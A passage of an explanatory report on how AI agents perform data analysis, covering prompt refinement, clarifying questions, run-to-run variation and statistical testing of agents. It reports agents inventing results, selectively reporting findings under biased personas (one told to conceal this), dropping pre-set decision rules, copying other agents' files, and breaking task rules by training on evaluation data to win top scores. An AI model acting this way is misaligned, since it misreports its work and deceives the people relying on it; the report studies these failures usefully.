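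The researchers watched ten people use DocWrangler in one-hour think-aloud sessions. All ten started by writing an instruction rather than reading the documents, and learned about the data from the output. One participant asked for the symptoms in each transcript, got "pain when lying down" and "pain when sleeping" as separate entries, and only then realized that related symptoms should be grouped. A participant with medical training called the process "prompt rubber ducking", after programmers' habit of finding bugs by explaining their code to a rubber duck.

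Six of the ten participants turned open-ended questions into categories, which are easier to check. One wanted to know how much patients trusted their doctors and asked the model for a true-or-false label. The model labeled every transcript "true", so the participant switched to a five-point scale and compared the high scores with the low ones.

The researchers also logged more than 1,500 runs of a public version. As users revised their pipelines, 47% of prompts became more specific and 16% became simpler. Users made 150 requests for the built-in assistant to improve a prompt, and more than half of these included no notes about what was wrong. In response to one such request, the assistant rewrote "Extract the information from the ledger" as ten lines that named the exact fields. The assistant was making the user's choices, which is risky, but it made them once and in writing, where the user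 could read and correct them. The ten participants were all comfortable with technology, and most of the logged pipelines ran on GPT-4o mini, a small, now old model.

### From a poor score to a change

A team may know that its results are poor and still not know what to do about it. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 practitioners between February and May 2025. They worked on products such as legal search, medical transcription and voice assistants for cars, at organizations ranging from tiny startups to very large companies. Seventeen had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements. One recalled asking colleagues, "If we get a groundedness score of 0.5, what do we do?" (Groundedness means how far an answer rests on the documents the system retrieved.) The best answer they got was that the team would watch for trends.

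The interviews suggest two reasons why teams struggle to decide what to change. Sometimes the feedback is valid but vague. A woman who tested one team's chatbot found it patronizing, but the team could not tell from this whether to change the prompt, the persona or the length of the answers. In other cases the result is precise but could have many causes, including the prompt, the model, its settings and the documents it retrieves. Some teams started from scratch, while others released the product with known faults.

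Disagreement about the goal made the problem worse. At one company, designers, product managers and engineers discovered in a meeting that they had been talking about different things. They settled on groundedness, which an interviewee described as the measure they were "rejecting the least".

van der Maden and colleagues recommend planning the evaluation along with the product, keeping a log of what each change did, and changing one thing at a time. One interviewee's team tied every test to a requirement, so a failed test showed which requirement the product had missed. The evidence for these recommendations is thin, since it consists of what practitioners said about their own work, and nobody compared teams that followed the advice with teams that did not. With an agent, each change also needs many runs, because a single success proves little.

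Tests tied to requirements would help the retailer's team more than an overall score such as 80%. If the refund check passes in ten runs out of ten and the time-zone check in eight, the team knows to rewrite the time-zone instruction.

### A working procedure

The findings can be combined into a procedure, although no study has tested all of it. The team starts by reading outputs, before anyone writes a long prompt. For the revenue agent, the team would run the short prompt many times on the same database snapshot and compare the reports. Wherever two reports disagree, the agent has either made an error or settled an open choice in two ways. If the less common interpretation appears in 10% of runs, the team has a 65% chance of seeing it at least once in 10 runs and an 88% chance in 20.

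Comparing runs will not reveal a wrong choice that the agent makes every time. To catch it, someone who knows the business has to read the reports, preferably alongside figures the company already trusts.

The team then records each requirement as it comes up, along with the decision behind it, in a version-controlled file. Answering one question often raises another. For example, once the finance team has confirmed that refunds count, it still has to decide whether a refund belongs to the week of the purchase or the week of the repayment, a choice it may never have had to make before.

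Each requirement also needs a check, which should be an ordinary program wherever possible. The revenue agent's list might begin like this:

| Requirement | How it came up | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Deduct refunds in the week the customer is repaid | Two runs on one snapshot differed by exactly the week's refunds | Recalculate the total from the orders and refunds tables |
| End the week at midnight on Sunday, Chicago time | An analyst compared a report with the old program's figure | Use a test database with one large order late on Sunday evening |
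| Leave out test orders | The finance manager noticed a $1 sale to a colleague | Add a test order and confirm that the total stays the same |
| Warn the reader if a day has no data | A report showed zero sales on a Saturday without comment | Delete one day's orders and look for the warning |

Even when the prompt leaves out a requirement because the model already follows it, the team keeps running the check for it. After changing the prompt or the model, the team reads a new batch of outputs, since the changed behavior may reveal requirements nobody had thought of.

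### Having the agent ask

Some choices will still first come up during a run, and the agent could then stop and ask. *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents do this on data science tasks. In 51 tasks, the agent had to build a model that predicted one column of a table. The researchers renamed the correct column, added an equally plausible decoy and changed the prompt so that it no longer showed which one to predict. For example, a task about bicycle rentals originally asked for "count". The altered version asked for "value" and offered two columns called val_1 and val_2.

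Five agents predicted the wrong column in 39% to 63% of these tasks. These failures were silent because the agents' programs ran, their submissions were valid, and at most 4% of their final answers flagged the ambiguity in a way that let the user overrule the choice.

When the researchers let the agents ask one short question and had another model answer it truthfully, the share of tasks with the right column rose from 26–55% to 71–96%. The agents were much worse at judging when a question was necessary. When the prompt encouraged questions, they also asked on tasks that were already clear, and 88% of one agent's needless questions in the column tasks were about style. When the prompt discouraged questions, some agents stopped asking altogether, as GPT-5.4 did in a second set of tasks that left out how the work would be scored. Under the same prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro did well in the column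 tasks, where it asked questions on 94% of the ambiguous tasks and none of the clear ones, but it did not do as well on the second set.

*HiL-Bench* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in database queries and software tasks. When models had all the information they needed, they solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to notice what was missing and ask a person for it, the best model solved 38%. On software tasks, models solved 64% to 88% with full information, but the best model solved only 12% when it had to ask for what was missing.

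A general instruction to ask when unsure is therefore unreliable, and it is safer for the team to name the choices the agent should ask about. The revenue agent's prompt could require it to ask whenever it finds a type of transaction that the written rules don't cover and that would change the total by more than 1%. If nobody is there to answer when the report runs, the agent could give both totals and explain the difference.

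### Will better models make this unnecessary?

Some evidence suggests that all this work could become obsolete as models get better at inferring what people mean. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, the reasoning model o3-mini guessed 44.7% of unstated requirements, about a fifth more than Llama 3.3 70B. Among the nine models tested on the Upwork jobs, those that better understood the client's requirements after asking questions also tended to deliver more working software. GPT-6 Astra did best on both measures.

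But GPT-6 Astra completed only 67% of those jobs, even though it could ask the simulated client as many questions as it liked before starting. Stronger models were also not consistently better at the column tasks. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong column more often than the much smaller GPT-5.4 Nano (63% against 47%), while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so slightly less often than Gemini 3 Flash (39% against 43%). Stoisser and colleagues had designed the tasks so that nobody could work out the right column from the prompt and the data, so even a better model could only have recognized that it didn't know the answer.

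How much a better model helps depends on where the missing information is. If it is common knowledge, such as the convention that a report begins with a summary, a better model will probably supply it. If it is in the company's files, an agent with access to them may find it, though current agents often miss such details. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026) compared what coding agents worked out before writing code with a list of what they needed to know. The agents were best at identifying the purpose and scope of a task and weaker on details such as what the data mean. OpenAI's Codex identified 41.9% of the points about data.

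The hardest case is information that someone knows but has not written down, or a decision that nobody has made yet. *SWE-Clar* found that, of the requirements clients in the Upwork jobs had left out of their first request, an average of 69% came up in the first quarter of the recorded conversation and the rest later. If the finance team has not decided which week a refund belongs to, the agent cannot infer the answer, and a more capable model will only make a more plausible guess.

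## Data analysis: plausible results that disagree or are wrong

When a coding agent fixes a bug, the project's tests give some evidence that the program now works. A data analysis seldom comes with such tests, because nobody knows the correct answer beforehand. A query that runs without error may still answer the wrong question. Even when an error message appears, it often comes late and gives little clue to which earlier step went wrong, according to *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists*, a survey of data agents by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026).

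A data question can also have several answers that a statistician could defend. Last week's revenue has one correct value once the finance team has settled the definition. But suppose the retailer's marketing manager asks whether a four-week discount in spring raised sales. Revenue rose by 8% compared with the four weeks before the discount, and by 1% compared with the same four weeks a year earlier. The first comparison mixes the effect of the discount with the usual spring upturn, and the second mixes it with everything else that changed in a year.

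Human researchers disagree in the same way. In a 2018 experiment, 29 teams analyzed one dataset to test whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

### Many AI analysts, one dataset

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, repeated that experiment with agents. The study used the soccer data, a randomized trial of whether AI tools change how long programmers take, and American election surveys with questions on television news and political views. Each task fixed the estimand, the exact quantity to estimate. For the soccer data, this was the difference in the probability of a red card between dark- and light-skinned players, after adjustment for other factors. Without a fixed estimand, two agents could disagree just because they had measured different things.

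The researchers combined four models with five personas, which are instructions about the attitude the agent should take. One persona told the agent to be neutral, one to doubt the hypothesis and one to expect it to be true. The other two told it to search for supporting results, and the stronger of them also told it not to mention this in its report. A separate model read the full trajectory of each of the 4,946 runs and passed 3,303 (67%). It rejected runs that invented results, estimated the wrong quantity or left out the uncertainty.

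Among the election analyses that passed, some estimates were positive and others negative. The conclusions also depended heavily on the persona. The share of runs that found the hypothesis supported was higher with the persona that searched hardest for support than with the most skeptical one, by 34 percentage points on the election data and 66 on the programming trial. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed this gap but did not close it. Merely describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible had a modest effect.

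The audit may be biased because the auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the four analysts. Its analyses had the lowest rejection rate (18%, against 48% for Qwen3 Coder). They may have been the best, or the auditor may have favored work that resembled its own.

The 34 to 66 points measure the effect of deliberately changing the instructions, so they do not show how much results vary for a team that keeps one prompt and one model.

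### Variation under one fixed prompt

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude Code agents the same instructions and no personas. The agents analyzed ten years of trading in a large American stock fund and answered six questions, such as how fast trading volume had changed. On that question, the middle half of the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points a year.

The choice to measure volume in dollars or in shares explained 95% of the variation in estimates. Agents that used dollars typically found growth of about 6.1% a year, while agents that counted shares found a decline of about 4.6%. Both can be true because the price of a share rose over the period. Among agents that made the same choice, the middle half of the estimates spanned no more than 0.25 points. On market efficiency, however, no single choice explained more than 17% of the variation.

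Part of the spread came from using two models. For market efficiency, 87% of the agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose one family of measures, and all of those running Claude Opus 4.6 chose another. Gao and Xiao also ran 35 Codex agents, whose estimates of volume growth spanned only 1.7 points because 34 of them counted shares, even though the question still allowed other measures.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, come closest to isolating run-to-run variation. They ran Claude Code 20 times with one model and Codex 20 times with another, using the same prompt each time. The agents tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, using survey data that 73 human teams had already analyzed. Two of the 20 Claude Code runs and three of the 20 Codex runs concluded that it does. A team that ran either agent once would have had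 roughly a 10% to 15% chance of getting this minority conclusion, and nothing in the report would have shown that most runs disagreed with it.

### Do agents vary less than human researchers?

Alizadeh and colleagues found that agents did not converge on a standard analysis, even though many people use the same few models. Claude Code produced an average of 53 estimates per run and Codex 18, while a sample of 20 human teams produced 16 each. The agents' estimates and verdicts were mostly close to those of the human teams, eight of 72 of which had declared the hypothesis supported.

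Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Codex matches the diversity of human researchers and Claude Code exceeds it, but this depends on how diversity is measured. They also scored how much pairs of analyses overlapped in their choices, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical. The median was 0.70 for Codex pairs and about 0.45 for both human pairs and Claude Code pairs, so Codex varied less than people did by this measure. Both agents also used a narrower selection of countries, a choice that had caused much of the disagreement among the human teams.

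Similarly, all 150 agents that studied the stock fund fitted a trend line, and none used the relative changes that 58% of human teams had preferred, though the wording of the instructions may have encouraged this. Agents can disagree with each other as much as people do and still leave out whole types of analysis, so the spread across agent runs may understate how uncertain the answer is.

### Opposed conclusions that pass review

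Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, tested whether a stated belief alone can change an agent's findings. They used four disputed questions: immigration and support for the welfare state, coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. For each, they wrote two personas with a short paragraph stating opposing beliefs and the same instruction to analyze the data rigorously. Each of the 160 agents fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, saw the results as it went, and then chose one of the 100 models to report.

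The two sides reported different results on all four questions. On immigration, the gap was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. A smaller gap remained when the researchers shuffled the data so that immigration had no real connection with welfare attitudes. The two sides' results were nearly identical in the first round, then drifted apart as each agent used earlier results to decide what to try next. The choice of a final report widened the gap further.

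Alizadeh and colleagues also gave agents a belief about immigration, but the agents' estimates barely changed. Differences in study design could explain this. Miao and colleagues compared two opposite beliefs and looked at the one result each agent selected, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with none and averaged all the estimates in a run. If beliefs mainly affect which result an agent selects, averaging would hide most of the effect, but nobody has tested this.

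Claude Code responded much more strongly when Alizadeh and colleagues explicitly asked for the results that best fitted the hypothesis. It concluded that the hypothesis was supported in 18 of 20 runs, compared with two under the original prompt, although its estimates hardly changed. Codex went from three to five. Under the original prompt, ten of Claude Code's 20 conclusions cited a decision rule written in advance, such as requiring four of six estimates to be negative and significant. Under the new prompt, only two did. Claude Code mostly reached its new conclusions by leaving out the rule, and a reader can check whether the rule is missing.

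Most of the opposed reports in the four-question experiment passed review. An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 (86%). Human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics judged 40 of the reports, three reviewers to each, and a majority passed 31 (78%), though the human reviewers agreed with each other only weakly. All the reviewers read a summary of the method about as detailed as a published article would give. A pass therefore means that the described method was reasonable, but the code could still have had faults.

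### The m-value

If each report looks reasonable by itself, a reader needs to know how it compares with the other reports that the same data could have produced. Miao and colleagues propose measuring this with the m-value (short for multiverse value), which is calculated by varying the analysis while keeping the data fixed. A p-value, by contrast, measures how often the same analysis of new data would give a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect.

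To calculate it, the researchers first have agents with opposing and neutral personas analyze the data in many ways, and keep every analysis, including those the agents would not have reported. Next, they discard analyses that fail a review for major errors. They then find the share of the remaining results that are less than or equal to the reported result, t, and the share that are greater than or equal to it. The m-value is twice the smaller share:

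m(t) = 2 × min(share of results ≤ t, share of results ≥ t).

The doubling follows the convention for two-sided p-values, since a result can be extreme in either direction.

For the immigration question, the agents produced 4,392 analyses that passed review, at a cost of about $100. One human team had reported a strongly negative effect, with a z-score (the estimate divided by its standard error) of −12.2. That result had an m-value of 0.03, so about 1.5% of the agents' analyses gave a result at least as negative. The middle 95% of the agents' z-scores ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so the same data could support a significant effect in either direction.

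If the human teams' results had been random draws from the agents' analyses, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05. In fact 13.5% did, as did 40% of the statistically significant human results. Significant results tend to be extreme anyway, so the 40% should be compared with the agents' own significant results, 16.7% of which fell below 0.05. Miao and colleagues see the excess as consistent with selective reporting. But about a fifth of the human analyses used methods the agents had not tried, which may explain some of the excess.

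A low m-value shows that a result is unusual, not that it is wrong. The measure is useful when the analyses behind it are mostly sound, but misleading when they share a mistake. In the earlier example of the revenue agent's two open choices, 9% of runs reported $412,000, the highest of the four totals. If all four had passed review, that report's m-value would be 2 × 0.09 = 0.18. If the agent had instead forgotten to deduct refunds in 98% of runs, only 2% of reports would be at or below the correct $381,000, and the correct report would have an m-value of 0.04.

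### Plain errors

Many wrong results are errors rather than differences of opinion. Zhang and Branson (2026), in *Neurodata Without Boredom*, asked Claude Code and Codex to convert the data from eight neuroscience papers into a common format, three times per paper each. All 48 runs produced a correctly formatted file that worked with the next program. Only 11 matched the researchers' own solutions on every measure, including the number of trials and neurons, though some mismatches were harmless differences in units.

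Two researchers also graded each step on a five-level scale. The same agent's three runs received different grades on more than 20% of the steps, and on about 5% the grades ranged from "incorrect" to a match with the reference. One run averaged the brain recordings over intervals so long that much of the activity disappeared. This made the later analysis score higher than the reference, so anyone judging by that score would have preferred the faulty version.

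Zhang and Branson used two other agents as judges to find the mistakes. Without a reference solution, one judge caught 28% of them and the other 56%. With a reference, they caught 72% and 86%, but about two thirds of their warnings were false alarms. Newer models and a better prompt raised the average score to 91%, but some runs were still faulty.

### Making silent errors loud

A program can catch some of these errors while the agent works. Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Fail Loudly*, first examined an existing data agent, DS-STAR, on 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks. It scored zero on 580 of them, and in 405 of those cases it gave a wrong answer with no sign of failure. One task was to place two top-five rankings side by side. The agent joined the tables without specifying which rows belonged together, so the database paired each row in one table with every row in the other and returned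 a tidy table of 25 rows.

Their system, RADAR, makes the agent submit each operation in a structured form that names its input tables and its output. After each operation, RADAR records what it has observed about the tables, such as their columns, row counts and values. It checks each new query against these records before running it:

- If a query uses a column name that appears in none of its inputs, RADAR rejects it.
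- If a query joins two tables of several rows each without a matching condition, RADAR asks for one, or for confirmation that the agent wants every combination. This rule catches the 25-row table.
- If a query filters on a value that the column does not contain, RADAR rejects it, but only if it has a complete list of the column's values. When the full list is "USA" and "Canada", a filter for "United States" fails at once. If RADAR has seen only part of the column, it lets the query through.

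Some query results are suspicious but may be correct, such as a result with no rows. In these cases, RADAR runs the query, reports the information it has about the values involved and lets the agent decide.

With the same underlying model, RADAR made 289 silent errors and DS-STAR made 405. RADAR failed to deliver an answer on 24 tasks, compared with 84 for DS-STAR. The two systems also differ in ways other than the checks, including how they search for relevant files. A fairer test of the checks is to compare RADAR with a version that has its checks, feedback and automatic repairs switched off, which made 377 silent errors.

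Even with the checks, RADAR was silently wrong on 27% of the tasks. Errors in combining and transforming tables fell from 12.4% of delivered answers to 3.7%, but errors in choosing which data to use fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. For example, a query that adds up gross sales instead of net sales uses a real column and a valid filter, so it passes the checks.

### Errors that recur in every run

Comparing runs exposes an error only if some of the runs avoid it. *DMAIC-Bench* contains 97 tasks modeled on industrial quality control, where an analysis is valid only if an earlier check succeeds. For example, an engineer should use a control chart to confirm that a process is stable before calculating how well it stays within its limits. The benchmark pairs datasets that pass a check with datasets that fail it at the same point in the work.

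Across 13 recent models, the agents continued correctly in 92% of the cases where the check passed, but responded correctly in only 19% of the cases where it failed. In 174 of the errors, the agent correctly recorded that the check had failed and then ran the analysis that this result ruled out.

The benchmark counts such an analysis as an error even if the final report leaves it out. Experts who read a sample of the reports were more lenient, but they still estimated that the reports relied on invalid evidence in 47% of the cases with a failed check (uncertainty range 31% to 61%).

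The errors were especially persistent on the 18 tasks mentioned earlier, where a failed check called for a different analysis. In 216 of 234 first attempts, the agent calculated the invalid figure anyway, and only six attempts completed the correct analysis. Most agents kept failing these tasks on repeated attempts.

Changing the prompt helped some models and harmed others. Telling the agents that a justified stop counts as finishing the job raised GPT-6 Astra's accuracy after failed checks from 23% to 79%, but its accuracy after passed checks fell from 82% to 67% as it began to stop when it should have continued. DeepSeek-V4-Pro stayed at 23% after failed checks. In a smaller follow-up, stating the statistical rules explicitly improved DeepSeek-V4-Pro's decisions to stop by 25 points with almost no downside, while GPT-6 Astra lost 42 points on decisions to continue. A team that adds such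 a rule should therefore test its own model on both data that fail the check and data that pass it.

### A procedure for the analyst

An analyst should first define the quantity to estimate. For example, "Did the discount work?" could become "By what percentage did the discount change weekly revenue after refunds, over the four weeks it ran?" She should also write down in advance what result would count as a yes. Results vary much less when agents are given a precise method. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team from the soccer experiment, the agents' estimates clustered around that team's original figure.

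The second step is to list the remaining choices and decide which options are defensible before seeing any results. Gao and Xiao divide this work among several agents. One lists the options, another rejects the invalid ones, a third writes a script that runs a grid of the remaining combinations, and a fourth reviews the script. For ten published management papers, this took a median of 3.2 hours of agent time and $56 per paper. Listing the options is more efficient than repeated runs, which mostly rediscover the same few choices. But the list can miss an option, so a few independent runs with different models are still worthwhile.

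Those runs should not see one another's work. In early trials by Gao and Xiao, agents that could reach each other's files copied results from them. Written reviews from other agents barely changed the spread of estimates. Showing the agents five top-rated reports led many to switch methods without an analytical reason. For trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars changed to shares, and 68% of those that had used shares changed to dollars.

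Next, the analyst reports the spread and the choice that causes most of it. Suppose she allows two comparison periods and is unsure whether to include a week with a public holiday:

| Comparison | Holiday week included | Holiday week left out |
|---|---|---|
| Four weeks before the discount | +8% | +7% |
| Same four weeks a year earlier | +1% | −1% |

The holiday changes the estimate by one or two points, and the comparison period changes it by seven or eight. She can tell the marketing manager that the estimates run from −1% to +8%, and that the answer depends on whether spring sales would have risen anyway. An average of the four numbers would hide this. This dependence on one choice is fairly common in published research. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had agents re-estimate the main claims of 324 finance papers. For 16% of the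 claims that an effect exists, a single choice decided whether the result held. Some of that fragility may come from the agents' errors, or from the substitute data they used for 77 papers.

Finally, the analyst traces every figure in the report to code that ran. In pilot runs by Bertran and colleagues, some agents wrote confident reports with entirely invented results, and others repeated published findings they had learned in training. Gao and Xiao require scripts to generate every number in the final report so that agents don't copy any in themselves. For the discount question, the analyst would rerun the saved script on the saved data and check that it produces the 8%.

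A rerun shows where a number came from, but the code may still be wrong. In the assessments of the ten management papers, a reviewing agent found about 45 serious problems, including a statistical test that was labeled as a different test and would have produced plausible numbers. The analyst should also check intermediate results, such as the number of orders in each period, against trusted figures. If the question comes up every week, she can have the agent rerun the checked script instead of writing a new query each time.

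## Testing an agent whose results vary

Suppose the retailer's team now has a list of requirements and a check for each one. It wants to know whether the revenue agent is good enough to use and, whenever someone changes the prompt or the model, whether the new version is better than the old one. Answering either question reliably can take hundreds of runs.

### Is the agent good enough?

The success rate a team needs depends on whether someone checks the agent's output. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable if nobody does. Suppose the finance manager reads every report before it goes out, so the team decides that 90% is enough.

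The team can't tell from eight correct reports in ten runs whether the agent meets the 90% target. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of experiments. For eight successes in ten runs, the interval is 49% to 94%, so the agent might fail half the time or meet the target. For 80 successes in 100 runs, the interval is 71% to 87%, and the team can conclude that the agent falls short.

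An agent that passes every test run may still fail in deployment. If it fails in 1% of runs, it has a 4.9% chance of getting through 300 runs without a failure (0.99³⁰⁰). A team that sees 300 clean runs can therefore say, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit after n clean runs is 3/n, so a limit of 0.1% takes 3,000 clean runs. A 1% failure rate means about one wrong report every two years for an agent that writes a weekly report, and ten wrong refunds a day for an agent that handles 1,000 refunds a day.

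### A lead that disappeared

Comparing two versions is harder than testing one, because both sets of results vary. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a comparison of two agent configurations on five programming tasks, each scored from 0 to 1. After one run per task, one configuration led by an average of 0.054. Its whole lead came from a single task, on which it scored 0.300 higher.

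Jarmak then ran each configuration three times per task. The lead shrank to 0.0035, with a confidence interval from −0.0005 to 0.0074. On the task that had produced the lead, both configurations now scored 0.800 every time. One unusually low score in the first comparison had made the other configuration look better.

### 584 runs of one task

Published figures on run-to-run variation, such as the spread of 2.2 to 6.0 points on SWE-bench Verified, mostly describe averages over many tasks. A team that uses its agent for one job needs to know how much the results of that job vary. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, measured this by having agents do one machine-learning job 584 times.

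The agent's task was to improve a program that predicts whether a US airline flight will leave at least 15 minutes late. The program trains a model on 100,000 flights from 2005. In each run, the agent could rewrite the training code and try up to 40 versions, scoring each on 100,000 flights from 2006. The researchers then scored the final program on a million flights from 2006 that no agent had seen.

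The score was AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen late flight above a randomly chosen on-time one. A model that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The agents' starting program scored 0.7148.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka call each combination of one harness and one model a "pairing." They first ran six harnesses on several open-weight models, usually three times per pairing, for 116 runs. They then ran six pairings (three harnesses, each with two models) 52 times each, for 312 runs. The last 156 runs used the same three harnesses with a larger model.

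In the 312 runs, every program that followed the rules beat the starting program. The averages of the six pairings ranged from 0.7361 to 0.7456, a spread of 0.0095. Runs of the same pairing typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107, so the result of a single run depended more on chance than on the choice of pairing.

The researchers also calculated how often a small test would mislead a team. They took every possible set of three runs from each of two pairings that used the same model, and compared the averages. The weaker pairing came out ahead in 28% to 44% of these comparisons, depending on the pairings, against the 50% expected from choosing at random.

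Switching to a larger model had a clearer effect. The three harnesses scored 0.0091 higher on average with GLM-5.3 than with the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash (95% confidence interval 0.0066 to 0.0115), at about 15 times the list price. With this many runs, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but a team that ran each model once would have had a 28% chance of seeing the smaller one score higher.

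The gain also depended on the harness, and was 0.0152 with one named pi and 0.0067 and 0.0055 with the other two. The researchers noticed this pattern only after seeing the data, and it was no longer clear when they scored the same programs on flights from 2007. Still, the pattern is a reason for a team to test the exact combination it plans to use.

### The highest scores broke the rules

Ten of the 312 runs broke the rules of the task. In five, the agent added the 2006 flights to its training data, though the rules allowed them only for evaluation. In the other five, the program calculated some of its inputs from the whole batch of flights it was scoring, so the prediction for one flight depended on which others were in the batch.

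These ten runs included the seven highest scores. Without them, the best score fell from 0.8293 to 0.7695, while the spread between the pairings' averages barely changed. A team that kept only the highest-scoring run would probably have kept one that broke the rules.

The scores alone could not expose the violations, because no agent saw the hidden flights and the extra training data from 2006 may really have improved the predictions. The researchers found the violations by running programs that traced how each delivered script used the evaluation flights and the scoring batch, then checking every flagged script. This method catches only the kinds of violation that someone thought to look for.

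Prevention is more reliable. A team can keep the correct answers on a separate scoring service, so the agent can request a score but cannot train on the answers. The team can also put the same row in several different batches and check that its prediction stays the same.

### Running the job several times and keeping the best result

Three runs are too few to rank pairings, but they can still yield a better program. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka calculated what a team would gain by running a pairing several times, rejecting any run that broke the rules and keeping the program that did best on the evaluation flights. With three attempts, the median score on the hidden flights rose by 0.0081 (95% confidence interval 0.0063 to 0.0098). With ten, it rose by 0.0136.

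Extra attempts helped mainly by protecting against a bad run. Going from one attempt to ten raised the 5th percentile of scores by 0.0240 and the 95th by only 0.0076. At list prices, three attempts cost about $2 and ten about $8, not counting the work of checking for violations.

The method requires a trustworthy way to score each attempt. It could work when the revenue agent proposes a repair to the data pipeline, because the team can test each repair, but it would not work for the weekly report, because nobody has a score that shows which of three revenue figures is right.

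A good score can overstate the gain. When the researchers applied the programs to a million flights from 2007, the average improvement over the starting program fell from 0.0280 to 0.0092. Of the 446 programs that followed the rules, 33 did worse than the starting program. The benefit of keeping the best of three fell to 0.0022. Much of the agents' improvement was specific to 2006, so a team should confirm its choice on later data.

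The score should also match the decision the team has to make. In an illustration by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, a company has a million cases a month, of which 1% are positive, and two models with AUCs of 0.7695 and 0.7471. The model with the higher AUC finds more of the positive cases if staff can review 20,000 cases (1,351 against 1,287), but fewer if they can review only 5,000 (562 against 603).

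All these figures come from one job with one dataset and could be quite different elsewhere. The flight data also included the actual departure time, which nobody would know in advance, so the AUCs don't show how predictable delays are, but this affected every pairing equally.

### How many runs does a comparison need?

A standard formula gives the number of runs of each version:

n = 15.7 × s² / d²

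Here s² is the variance of a single run's result and d is the difference the team wants to detect. The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the versions are equally good, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of size d (80% power). Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka round 15.7 up to 16.

Suppose a team working on the flight task wants to detect a difference of 0.005 AUC. With a standard deviation of 0.0107, it needs 15.7 × 0.0107² / 0.005², or 72 runs of each version.

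For results that are either right or wrong, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. Suppose the retailer's team wants to know whether a new prompt has raised the revenue agent's success rate from 80% to 85%. The variances are 0.16 and 0.1275, which average 0.144, so the team needs 15.7 × 0.144 / 0.05², or about 900 runs of each version. The number falls quickly for larger improvements:

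| Success rate of the new version (old version: 80%) | Runs of each version |
|---|---|
| 82% | about 6,000 |
| 85% | about 900 |
| 90% | about 200 |
| 95% | about 70 |

Jarmak advises choosing d, the smallest difference that would change the team's decision, before the test. If the new prompt costs nothing, a small gain might be enough. If the new version uses a model at 15 times the price, a two-point gain may not justify the switch, and then there is no reason to pay for 6,000 runs to detect it. The team can estimate the variance from a pilot, for which Jarmak cites a recommendation of at least 20 runs.

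A team with a fixed budget can instead use the formula to find the smallest change it could reliably detect. With 100 runs of each version, that would be a rise from 80% to about 93%. If such a test finds no clear difference, the new version may still be five points better or worse.

Small tests also tend to exaggerate the differences they detect, as Jarmak points out, because only unusually large gaps reach statistical significance in a small sample. A team that adopts a new prompt because of such a test should expect a smaller gain in use than the test showed.

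The budget also needs some margin, because in the first part of the flight study, the most expensive of three identical runs typically cost 2.2 times as much as the cheapest.

### Comparing versions task by task

The figure of 900 assumes that the two versions face unrelated sets of tasks. If both versions attempt the same tasks, the team can compare them on each task and average the differences. When s_A² and s_B² are the variances of the two versions' results and cov is the covariance between them, the average difference over n tasks has variance

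(s_A² + s_B² − 2 cov) / n.

If both versions tend to succeed on the easy tasks and fail on the hard ones, the covariance is positive, which makes the comparison more precise. When the two variances are equal and the results have correlation r, the team needs only 1 − r times as many runs. A correlation of 0.5 would cut the 900 runs to 450.

Matching the tasks removes differences between tasks from the comparison but not differences between runs, so how much it saves depends on why the agent fails. If most failures are systematic, the two versions will mostly fail the same tasks, so the correlation between their results will be high and the saving large. If the agent has an 80% chance of success on every task, the correlation is zero and matching saves nothing.

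For pass-or-fail results, McNemar's test compares two versions of an agent using only the tasks on which they disagree. Suppose a team runs an old prompt and a new one once each on 100 tasks. Both succeed on 70 tasks and both fail on 12. Only the old prompt succeeds on 5, and only the new one succeeds on 13. The new prompt leads by 83 to 75, and the test statistic is (13 − 5)² / (13 + 5) = 3.56. That is below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level, so the lead could be luck.

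*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* applies this test to tasks that an agent solved in all three runs. When the researchers rewrote the instructions to state what counted as success, an agent using GPT-5 solved 48 more tasks in all three runs, a net gain far larger than chance would explain.

The comparison is valid only if both versions get the same task. Jarmak had to abandon matching in one planned experiment because one version would have received a transformed copy of the code and the other the original. Both versions of the revenue agent need the same database snapshot.

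Results for each task also show declines that an average hides. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after further training on 104 banking support tasks. The average success rate rose from 48% to 62%, but the observed rate fell on 28 tasks. Some of those drops were probably due to chance, but a team should still check whether they include a task it depends on.

### Repeated runs are not new tasks

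If a team that needed 900 runs took ten weekly snapshots and ran the agent 90 times on each, it would measure the agent's performance on those ten weeks very precisely but learn little about how it performs on other weeks.

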